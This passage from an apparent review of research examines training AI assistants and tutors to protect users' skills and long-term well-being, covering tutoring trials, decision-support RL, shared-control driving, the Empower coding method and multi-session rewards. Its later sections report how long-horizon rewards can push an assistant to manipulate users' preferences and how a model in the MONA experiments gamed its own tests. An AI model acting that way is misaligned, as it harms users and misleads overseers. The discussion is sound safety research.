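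Simulated scores may also undervalue a good tutor. In the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, two experimental versions of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, raised the simulated student's success rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, compared with 33.1 for GPT-4o. Yet LearnLM did well in the British classroom trial by Google and Eedi. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils who had received its help answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose human tutors worked without AI. The intervals around these figures overlap, human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages, and the trial didn't include GPT-4o. The result is therefore a reason not to trust the simulated ranking, though it doesn't prove the ranking wrong.

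The best result with real students comes from a system that plans across problems. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a serious effort. For a randomly chosen half, a program also selected the difficulty of each practice problem, while the others went from easy to hard in a fixed order.

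The program represents a student by three numbers: how well they start, the highest level they could reach by doing all the problems, and how fast they improve. It updates its estimates using the student's attempts and a language model's rating of their chats. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one with the best predicted outcome, and assigns the first problem in that sequence. Chung and colleagues set the remaining parameters using data from students in an earlier pilot course.

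On a final written exam taken without devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (p < 0.05). The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. Most of the others dropped out or were excluded under rules set in advance, and the two groups lost similar shares. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the gain seems to have come from students with the adaptive sequence spending more time and making more attempts. If so, motivation mattered a great deal, although none of the three numbers measures it.

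This trial shows that a simple simulated learner, fitted to real data, can help improve what people can do unaided months later. The program chose problems but didn't change what the chatbot said, so the trial didn't test EDUARDO's kind of reward. To test that, researchers would have to randomise students between EDUARDO, the same model before training and a version trained without the gates, then test everyone alone some weeks later. The version without the gates matters most, because it would show whether telling harms real students even though it did almost no harm to the simulated one.

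## Assistants trained to protect users' skills or widen their choices

Unlike a tutor's pupil, someone using an assistant at work usually just wants the task done, and anything they learn is a by-product. A few research groups have built assistants for this kind of use whose objectives include, besides a good result, what the person can do alone afterwards or how much choice they keep while working.

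### Deciding how to give advice

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program to decide how much of an AI's advice to show. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for instance, wants to become more flexible, so pilates, tai chi and yoga suit him better than running, dancing and rope skipping. For each question, the program could show the AI's recommendation with a reason, show only the reason, show both only if the participant clicked a button, or show nothing. The AI was simulated and recommended the worse set about a quarter of the time.

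The reward for each question is

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers that question correctly, $d$ is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept without help, and $\lambda$ sets how much learning counts. (There were four concepts: exercise intensity, the person's goal, their medical condition and safety.) The term $\lambda d$ works like a terminal value, and it comes from real people's answers rather than a simulated student's.

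To collect training data, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 33 questions each. On 24 of the questions, the form of help varied largely at random. The other nine were tests without help, given before, between and after two blocks of practice. Training started only after all the answers had been collected, so the researchers could add each test result to the reward for the help that came before it. This solves credit assignment only roughly, because every earlier question on a concept gets the same credit.

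The training algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each of which is the total reward to expect after giving help $a$ in situation $s$. After each recorded question it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + c\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation at the next question and $c$ is the size of the correction. To favour accuracy, the researchers set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 0, so only the current answer counts. To favour learning, they set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.99. The table covers 64 situations, which differ in the concept, whether the AI is right, how well the person has done so far, and whether they score high or low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking.

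The accuracy version mostly showed recommendations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong. A real assistant can't do this reliably because it lacks information about which of its answers are wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the program this information was unrealistic. For people low in need for cognition, the learning version most often showed a reason without a recommendation.

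They then tested the trained versions on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. The table gives the share of correct answers during practice, then on the final test without help.

| Experiment and need for cognition | Accuracy version | Learning version | Always recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70%, then 56% | 68%, then 66% | 65%, then 64% |
| First, high | 75%, then 61% | 66%, then 61% | 67%, then 63% |
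| Second, low | 77%, then 62% | 68%, then 62% | 67%, then 58% |
| Second, high | 75%, then 63% | 67%, then 60% | 69%, then 63% |

The learning version beat the accuracy version on the final test only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition (p = 0.02). Those people were two points less accurate with it during practice, a difference that chance could explain. In the other three rows, people were eight or nine points less accurate during practice and learned no more. The learning version never did measurably better on the final test than showing the recommendation and reason every time.

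Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment learned less because they had 15 practice questions instead of 21. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the AI's reasons stated facts about exercises, while the task also required people to weigh goals against preferences. Both explanations are plausible, but the one positive result may also be due to chance. It is one of four comparisons, and it rests on six test questions with two options each, so someone guessing would score 50% on average.

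The training data were also limited. Each of the 142 people answered six test questions after receiving help, for a total of 852 answers across 256 combinations of situation and help, or about three per combination. A simulated student like EDUARDO's can supply far more answers. Real people's answers are better evidence of learning, but a program trained on so few may mostly learn noise.

A fixed rule of showing only the reason may have done better than the trained policy. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition who always saw only the reason scored 66% on the final test, against 58% for those who always saw the recommendation too (p = 0.04). This evidence is weak, because a comparison of all six policies found no significant difference in learning. The reason-only group also followed bad advice more often. When the AI was wrong, they got 76% of the questions wrong, against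 59% for those who saw recommendations. Help that teaches people facts may therefore do little to help them catch the assistant's mistakes.

The final test came immediately after practice, and the median participant finished the whole second experiment in about 14 minutes. Harvard's engineering school presents the system as a potential solution to the loss of expertise that over-reliance on AI causes over time, but neither experiment measured long-term effects.

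### Steering people towards what they can nearly do

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studies shared control, in which a person and a computer steer the same vehicle. The usual method blends their inputs, giving the computer a share $\alpha$ and the person $1-\alpha$. If the computer has most of the control, the car may take a corner well even though the driver steered badly, and the driver may wrongly conclude that they steered well.

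Proximal State Nudging starts from the idea, which comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. It estimates how learnable a state $s$ is, such as a position and speed on a race track, by the difference that help makes:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{alone}]$$

where $R$ is the score for the rest of the task. If the person can already manage, or would fail even with help, the difference is small. The planner then considers several short paths $\tau$ and takes the first step of the one with the highest value of

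$$J(\tau) = w_1 \bar\phi(\tau) + w_2 R(\tau)$$

where $\bar\phi(\tau)$ is the average learnability along the path, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ were both 0.5. The method also reduces the computer's share of control to $\alpha(1-\phi)$, so the person does more of the steering in states where they have more to learn. A racing driver may take a corner well from the ideal line but lose control after drifting wide. In that case, the planner would steer them wide more often so they can practise recovering.

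Srivastava and colleagues first tested Proximal State Nudging on a simulated student learning to land a spacecraft in a simple game. After training with it, the student landed better alone than after training with any other form of help or with none. They then ran two driving-simulator experiments, one on racing and one on parallel parking, with 30 people each. Everyone drove alone, practised, and drove alone again. In each experiment, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blending and ten without help.

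In the racing experiment, lap times improved about five times as much with Proximal State Nudging as with blending. People who practised alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. The Proximal State Nudging group drove more smoothly and more like an expert afterwards than the group that practised alone. In parking, the Proximal State Nudging group improved more than both other groups, but the statistical evidence was strong mainly for a starting angle that nobody had practised. From that angle, it improved more than seven times as much as the blending group.

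These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because each group had only ten people and, if the blending group barely improved, even a modest gain would be many times larger. The experiments also don't show that the learnability estimate caused the gains. Proximal State Nudging changed the car's route and was designed to give drivers more control in some places, and either change alone could help. To isolate the estimate's effect, researchers would need another group that got the same amount of help but was steered towards randomly chosen states.

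In the parking experiment, blending led to the fewest collisions during practice, so a reward for safe practice would have favoured it. But people who had used blending improved less than those who had used Proximal State Nudging.

Participants took the unaided tests minutes after practice, in a session of about an hour. The paper's subtitle refers to reducing skill atrophy, but participants were practising a skill rather than losing one they already had. Srivastava and colleagues leave long-term retention to later studies.

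They also suggest extending the method to coding assistants, which could offer a single token, a line or a whole function. But the learnability estimate could fail there, as some invented success rates show:

| Task | With help | Alone | Estimated learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has mastered it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The person can nearly do it | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Too hard even with help | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
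| Too hard for the person, easy for the assistant | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The task in the last row gets the highest estimate, although the person may contribute nothing and learn nothing. This problem gets worse as assistants improve, because tasks then move from the third row to the fourth. A better estimate would be based on how much people's unaided performance improves after they practise a task with help, but that requires a withdrawal test for each kind of task.

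### Writing only what is predictable

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, had a different aim. Coding assistants often write a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that stops before it makes such a choice for the programmer. Their objective is empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions influence what happens next:

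$$\max_{p(a \mid s)} I(a;\, s' \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the resulting state. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about the result from the actions. Someone facing four doors that lead to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, because their choice determines which of the four rooms they enter. If all four doors lead to the same room, their empowerment is zero.

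This quantity is hard to calculate for program code, so Ellis and colleagues use a simpler one. They consider the next token $x$ that the programmer will write and its influence on the rest of the program. That influence can't exceed the entropy of $x$, which is how unpredictable it is:

$$I(x;\, \text{future text} \mid \text{text so far}) \le H(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

When the next token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the outcome, so the assistant should write it and leave the programmer to type where there is a real choice.

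The training method, Empower, applies this idea to existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the actual continuation is. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation of $i$ tokens for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is the threshold. In other words, the probability of the whole continuation must stay above $2^{-\eta}$. The method needs no ratings from people and doesn't have to work out what the programmer wants.

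In tests with a simulated programmer, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32, which requires a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next 15 tokens are routine, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the programmer then has to choose between two equally likely options. Together, the routine tokens have a probability of 0.86, but adding either option lowers it to 0.43, so the assistant learns to stop before the choice.

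The human study used a much looser threshold of 4, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. The continuation then needs a probability of only about 0.06, so in the same example it could run through three even choices and stop before the fourth. Some of those may not be real choices for the programmer, since the language model isn't given the problem the programmer is solving. Still, the assistant that people used may have made more of their decisions than the method's description suggests.

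Eighteen participants worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and they later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the Empower assistant.

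The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. So people accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, the Empower assistant contributed less than half as much text. That could leave people with more practice, but the study can't show whether it did.

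Ellis and colleagues didn't test how well people worked unaided after using the assistants. The 25 minutes of unaided work came first, so that work can't show whether either assistant affected skill. Adding an unaided problem at the end wouldn't have separated the two assistants' effects, because everyone had used both by then. To compare the effects on skill, researchers would have to give each person only one assistant.

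### Options with the assistant and ability without it

Empowerment depends on what people can make happen with whatever tools they have at the time, so it can rise even as they become more dependent on an assistant. Suppose a programmer can produce any of 16 useful programs with an assistant, and four of them alone. If every choice has its intended result, the programmer's empowerment is 4 bits with the assistant and 2 bits without it. A year later, a better assistant has raised the number of possible programs to 64, but the programmer can write only two alone. Their empowerment has risen to 6 bits with the assistant and fallen to 1 bit without it.

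Whether it is bad for a person to lose skills in exchange for more options depends on which skills they need to keep. But an objective that measures only the options available with the assistant doesn't measure that loss.

Widening users' choices and protecting their skills sometimes require the same behaviour. An experienced programmer who has written the same opening lines hundreds of times loses nothing if an assistant types them, and has more time for the design. The two objectives conflict when a beginner is writing their first loop. Empower's threshold depends on what a language model can predict, regardless of what the user can write. Since the loop is easy to predict, Empower would train the assistant to write it, whereas an assistant meant to build skill would leave it to the beginner. As models improve, they may predict more of a typical program, so the same threshold would leave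 less for people to write.

A conflict can also arise when someone would learn from seeing a complete answer, as people did in the cover-letter experiments. An assistant trained with Empower would stop at the first important choice, so the user might never see a complete example. An assistant trained to protect skill would write more than that, at least during practice.

Protecting a driver's skill can mean temporarily giving up some control. A driver on the ideal racing line has more ways to get through the next corner than one who has drifted wide. An assistant that maximised the driver's immediate options would keep them on the line, while Proximal State Nudging might steer them off it so they can practise recovering.

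These conflicts arise partly because Empower measures the programmer's influence only through the next token. If empowerment were measured over months of work, including periods without the assistant, skills the programmer needed during those periods would increase it. But the developer would then have to predict what the programmer could still do alone, which is the same problem as estimating a terminal value.

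## Rewards that span several conversations: proposals and objections

A developer can wait three months to see what a user is able to do, rather than predict it, and train the assistant on the result. Several groups have proposed rewards that span several conversations. Critics reply that such rewards could give an assistant reasons to change its users in ways they wouldn't want.

### What the proposals would score

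In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users who opt in would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, such as whether they regret a decision or have moved closer to a goal. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate assistants, and train on them later if studies showed that the answers were valid. This order is sensible because a flawed measure does less damage when developers use it to evaluate an assistant than when they use it to train one.

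The proposal covers relationships, hard decisions and personal goals. Anderson and colleagues consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding and other productivity tasks. That exemption looks too broad, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less about a new library when they had an assistant. For people who want to learn from such work, the follow-up could be a short exercise without help instead of a question about regret.

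Anderson and colleagues also want users to choose the assistant's role. A concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges the user. A developer would learn from the choice whether the user wants the result or the ability to produce it. The developer could then train the concierge on the session's score alone and the coach mainly on what its users can later do without help.

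A cheaper alternative is to simulate long-term use. CollabLLM's simulated user lasts for one conversation, but newer simulators keep the same user across many sessions and can simulate months of use in a few hours. How much this helps protect users' skill depends on what the simulated user retains between sessions.

### Rewards for remembering the user

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) had 100 simulated users each work with an assistant on 20 problems from each of five test collections, one problem per session. Each user has three fixed preferences, such as wanting short replies with the main points at the end. The user keeps a draft answer and updates it only when a reply is both helpful and in the preferred style. If a reply ignores a preference, the user objects instead. After each session, the assistant writes a note about the user's preferences, which it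 can read in later sessions.

These notes helped. With them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 46.4% of the problems instead of 41.8%, users objected about twice per session instead of three times, and conversations were 9% shorter. Mehri and colleagues then trained smaller models to write better notes, using the reward

$$R(r, \varepsilon) = R_{\mathrm{coverage}}(r, \varepsilon) + R_{\mathrm{format}}(r)$$

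where $r$ is the note and $\varepsilon$ is the set of messages in which the user objected. A judge model scores how completely the note covers those objections without inventing anything, and the other term rewards correct formatting. With training, the success rate of one small model rose from 35.2% to 39.6%.

The note and the objections come from the same conversation, so the reward is still conversation-level, even though the benchmark runs over 20 sessions. The reward also has no term for the user's ability. Mehri and colleagues say that the final draft represents what the user learned, but the user wrote it with help. The simulated user's profile contains a persona and preferences, but no skill level that could change.

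Nineteen people also tested the notes, each doing three sessions with an assistant that kept notes and three with one that didn't. On coding problems, the median conversation fell from 8 turns to 6 with notes and rose from 8 to 10 without them. Nobody worked alone afterwards, so the study can't show an effect on skill. Better memory could even increase delegation, because someone who likes finished answers would get them sooner from an assistant that remembers this preference.

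Other recent rewards for memory have the same gap. *DeltaMem* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct updates to stored facts about the user, and *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) rewards finding the right passages from past conversations. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) follows 120 simulated users through ten life events each, but scores whether the assistant does what the user intends and works out their preferences. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) proposes a game-theoretic objective for long relationships. It measures how well the human partner does while working with the assistant, compared with what good cooperation between people would have achieved.

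Some tutoring systems are exceptions. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a language tutor whose reward includes long-term retention, and the Socratic tutor described earlier practises on a student who forgets. But remembering the learner isn't enough to make a tutor an exception. *RegulaTutor* (2026) adapts its teaching to a learner's history, yet its evaluation doesn't measure whether real learners retain anything or make progress.

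In MultiSessionCollab and LifeSim, the user's lasting preferences are fixed. The assistant can discover what the user is like but can't change the user, so training in these simulators can neither reward teaching nor expose manipulation. A better simulator would let the user's skill and reliance change with the kind of help they receive. Its designers would have to guess how fast each changes, and a wrong guess would train the assistant to help in the wrong way.

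### What one delayed comparison costs

With real people, nobody has to guess these rates, but measurement is slow and expensive. Suppose a developer gives two versions of an assistant to two random groups and tests everyone alone three months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

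people. For $d = 0.2$, that is 392. An effect of this size would be quite good, since the adaptive Python course in Taipei raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations over five months. Detecting 0.15 takes about 700 people per group.

These numbers don't allow for dropout. If 30% of people never take the final test, the developer has to recruit 560 per group, or 1,120 in total, to end up with 392 per group. After three months, those recruits yield one comparison for training, a judgment of which version is better. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine replies to a prompt produced 36 comparisons at once. A thousand delayed comparisons would require more than a million recruits. Recruiting more people also doesn't help if those who learned least are the ones who skip the test.

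Researchers need fewer people if they also test them at the start. If the first test has a correlation of 0.7 with the last, adjusting for it roughly halves the number needed. Training also doesn't require each comparison to be reliable. If the developer compares one user of each version and the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the user of the better version scores higher about 56% of the time. A model can learn from labels this noisy, but only if it gets a great many of them.

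### Which conversation gets the credit

Even a reliable comparison shows only which version did better, not which of its replies made the difference. Working out which earlier action caused a later outcome is called credit assignment. Adak and colleagues consider it a problem even within one tutoring conversation, and it gets much worse over several months. Suppose an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations builds up evenly over 60 sessions. Changing the assistant's behaviour in one session would then shift the final score by about 0.003 standard deviations. Detecting that shift would take 3,600 times as many people as detecting the overall effect, or about 1.4 million per group.

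Other things may affect the user between sessions, such as a course or advice from a colleague. The assistant also affects what evidence is available. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives a retail example in which a buyer who lets the shelves run empty gets no record of the customers who would have bought something. Similarly, an assistant that answers every question immediately gets no evidence of what the user could have worked out alone.

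The simplest solution is to spread the credit evenly. *Learning to Remember* (2026) does this for sessions in which an assistant stores information, giving each one the average score on the questions it answers later. Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, trace the credit more precisely. When their assistant uses a stored note in a later conversation, a judge model scores the resulting reply, and part of that score goes back to the decision to store the note:

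$$r^{\mathrm{truth}}_{\mathrm{past}} = r^{\mathrm{proxy}}_{\mathrm{past}} + \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{qual}}_{\mathrm{future}}$$

Here $r^{\mathrm{proxy}}$ is a language model's initial estimate of the information's value, $r^{\mathrm{qual}}$ is the quality of the later reply, and $\lambda$ sets how much the later reply counts. For example, a user might mention that coffee makes their heart race. If the assistant stores this and later suggests tea to help the user stay awake, the good suggestion raises the reward for storing it.

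This works because the program records when it wrote and used each note. There is no such record for a skill. Someone who solves a problem in June may have learned the method from a conversation in March, a textbook or a friend, and may not know which.

Another approach is to train a value model, a network that predicts the later outcome from the conversation so far, and use its predictions as the reward. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 aspects of users' behaviour, including whether someone will agree with the assistant, gain an insight or come back within a certain number of days. Their system logs return visits automatically, but measuring depression symptoms would have required surveying users,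 which they considered impractical at this scale.

Choosing replies only by the user's predicted return worked poorly, because the prediction hardly differed between candidate replies. In simulated conversations, this method raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for a weighted mix of 26 signals. Rewarding only the user's agreement, the easiest reaction to elicit, raised it by 1.47 points, nearly as much as the mix, but also reduced users' insights and shortened their messages. So an assistant meant to improve an outcome days away learned mainly from reactions within the conversation.

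Zhu and colleagues noticed this problem before release and deployed a version trained on the mix. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users per group, this version raised the share of users who came back after seven days by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight. The trial didn't measure symptoms or how people coped without the chatbot. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that people who use Ash more tend to improve more, but this may be because people who feel it helping keep using it.

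### A reason to change the user

Even if these practical problems were solved and a developer could follow every user for months, the reward could still go wrong. In an invented example, a user wants to learn to write their own reports, and the assistant's reward is the user's satisfaction after each session. Coaching gets 0.70 every time. Alternatively, the assistant could spend the first session persuading the user that learning to write is pointless. The user dislikes this session and rates it 0.20, but from then on is happy with finished reports and rates them 0.95.

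| Sessions that count | Coach every time | Persuade, then write the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 8.75 |

With a horizon of one session, the reward favours coaching. With a horizon of ten, it favours talking the user out of their goal.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem in general. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, including their preferences and beliefs, and consider a system that maximises, in simplified notation,

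$$R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + R_{\theta_2}(x_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(x_H)$$

Here $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$. The person judges $x_t$ according to their state of mind at that step, so the system can raise the total by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple case with two states of mind and one irreversible change between them. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average without it, causing the change becomes optimal once the horizon $H$ is long enough.

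It is hard to decide which of a person's preferences should count when the system can change them. Always using their initial preferences may hold them to views they would otherwise have outgrown, while using only their final preferences leaves the system free to change them in any way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found flaws in all of them. One of the most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no assistant, which sometimes rules out everything except doing nothing.

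This objection applies to the follow-up questions that Anderson and colleagues propose. An assistant can reduce regret by giving better advice, but also by convincing people that their decisions turned out well.

A developer can create such an incentive without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied programs trained to maximize only their immediate reward. In one test, a program repeatedly played a game against its past self, in which defecting raised its immediate reward and cooperating raised its future reward. A program trained only for immediate reward should defect. But when the researchers trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the programs could learn to cooperate. Which copies were kept depended on longer-run results that each copy's own training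 didn't take into account.

A company that trains on single conversations but regularly keeps the version with the best three-month retention would be selecting in a similar way. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that selection between copies led to earlier and larger changes in readers' interests. They tried to prevent this by moving each copy between separate groups of users, so it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. Moving the copies worked in their simplest tests but not in the news service.

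They also point out that a system can improve its results by driving away the users it serves badly. A follow-up survey that reaches only current users would reward an assistant for losing the dissatisfied ones.

### Short horizons with human foresight

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system optimized only for today's clicks will choose it, while a longer horizon would include the lost trust. An assistant that answers everything at once may have the same problem if the user's skill matters later.

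Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest a way to get foresight from people instead of from a long horizon. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The reward for each step is

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate result and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later on. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

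In one experiment in the MONA paper, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward came from passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it hadn't seen.

For an assistant, the overseer could be a teacher who reads each reply and judges whether it will help the user become independent. The teacher's approval would act as a terminal value based on foresight, but it must not depend on what actually happens to the user. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on observed outcomes, the system could again learn to exploit the reward over several steps. MONA therefore conflicts directly with training on delayed follow-ups.

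The restriction is a drawback here because people are not very good at predicting what will help students learn, as the mismatch between ratings and learning gains in StudentBench suggests. MONA also can't stop an assistant from flattering the user or the overseer within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, since they consider the current dangers limited and the method may reduce performance. They designed it for future AI whose plans people can't follow, so a developer could accept their argument and still train a present-day tutor on delayed tests.

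A developer could also give the overseer a forecast based on experiments with older assistants, like the surrogate indices described earlier. That seems compatible with MONA as long as the new assistant's own results don't feed back into its reward. Updating the forecast after every release would probably bring back part of the problem.

### Answers to the case for short horizons

One answer is to base the reward on users' tested ability instead of their approval. In the example with the reports, talking the user out of learning would not raise their score on a writing test. The assistant would still have an incentive to change the user, but without an incentive to change what people can do, it would have no incentive to teach. The developer would at least have chosen the change openly, and a test could verify it.

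An assistant rewarded for users' test scores could teach to the test, make people anxious about their skills so that they practise more, or discourage the weakest from taking it. Developers can limit these problems by trying to test everyone who started, including people who have since left, and by asking them how they found the experience. Developers would also have to justify their choice of skill because, as Carroll and colleagues note, any single standard imposed on people with changing preferences rests on a value judgment.

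Another answer is to train on single conversations and use long-run results only to evaluate finished versions. This is much more feasible, since comparing two versions takes 784 people who complete the test and can inform a decision that affects millions. Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that selecting versions can also reveal an incentive to change users. But choosing between two versions a few times a year optimizes for the measurement far less than a training run does. If the company also chooses based on users' tested ability, not retention, this seems the most practical use of long-run data for now.

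Users can also set the goal themselves. Someone might tell the assistant in January that they want to write their own reports by June, which gives it a standard set before it had much chance to influence them. Carroll and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. A user in coach mode who demands a finished report at midnight creates the same conflict.

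Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant briefly explain its objection in terms of the user's own goals, then let the user overrule it. This respects the user's choice, but the chess players' growing use of the best-move button suggests that it may not protect their skill. A product could let people decide in advance how easily they can leave coach mode, for example by having a change take effect the next day. That would suit some learners but would be a bad default for people with deadlines.

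### Paternalism and the pull of repeat use

Choosing a mode doesn't fully settle who decides what is good for the user. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) also call for longer horizons in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, but add that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that too much intervention can itself create dependence. A learner might gain a skill, for example, but practise it only when the assistant sends a reminder.

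Skill is an easier case than well-being because a user can name the skill they want and a test can show whether they have it. It is harder to decide how much improving that skill is worth to a user who also wants the work finished today, and only the user can really answer that.

The commercial incentives may be harder to deal with. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, moved from counting clicks to optimising "long-term value". Platforms mostly measured this value by whether people kept using the product. Return visits are attractive because they are easy to record, even though, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* notes, they are rare, late and only partly due to any one recommendation.

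A retention reward can penalise an assistant for teaching its users well. Suppose one version teaches 40% of its users to manage alone, and they stop coming, while another version teaches nobody and keeps all its users. Retention is 60% for the first and 100% for the second, so the second version earns the higher reward. Measuring retention over a year instead of a week would make this worse, because more of the users who had learned enough would have left by then.

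Retention still matters when people have to stay to learn. The language tutor in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* accounts for the probability that a learner will stay engaged, because many people drop out of online courses early. Suppose half the learners in a demanding course drop out and the rest remember 90% of the material, while a fifth drop out of an easier course and the rest remember 70%. If those who drop out remember nothing, learners remember an average of 45% from the demanding course and 56% from the easier one, so the easier course is better. Staying is useful here because it helps people learn, so a learner who finishes the course and never returns still counts as a success.

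Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether each mode optimises for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Disclosure would let outsiders notice a coach trained to maximise visits, but the provider still wouldn't know whether former users left because they had learned enough or because they had given up. Usage records look the same in both cases, so the provider would have to keep testing people after they stop using the product.
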